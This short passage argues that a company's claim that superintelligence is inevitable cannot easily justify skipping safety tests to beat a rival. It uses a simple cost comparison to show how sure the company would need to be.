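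People can also use a no-limit claim to justify dropping precautions. A company might argue that superintelligence is inevitable and that the company must skip safety tests to get there before a less careful rival. It would need evidence that the rival is close, that skipping the tests would change who wins, and that its own untested system would be safer than the rival's. If skipping the tests saves 10 and could lead to a loss of 1,000, the company has to be more than 99% sure of the whole argument.
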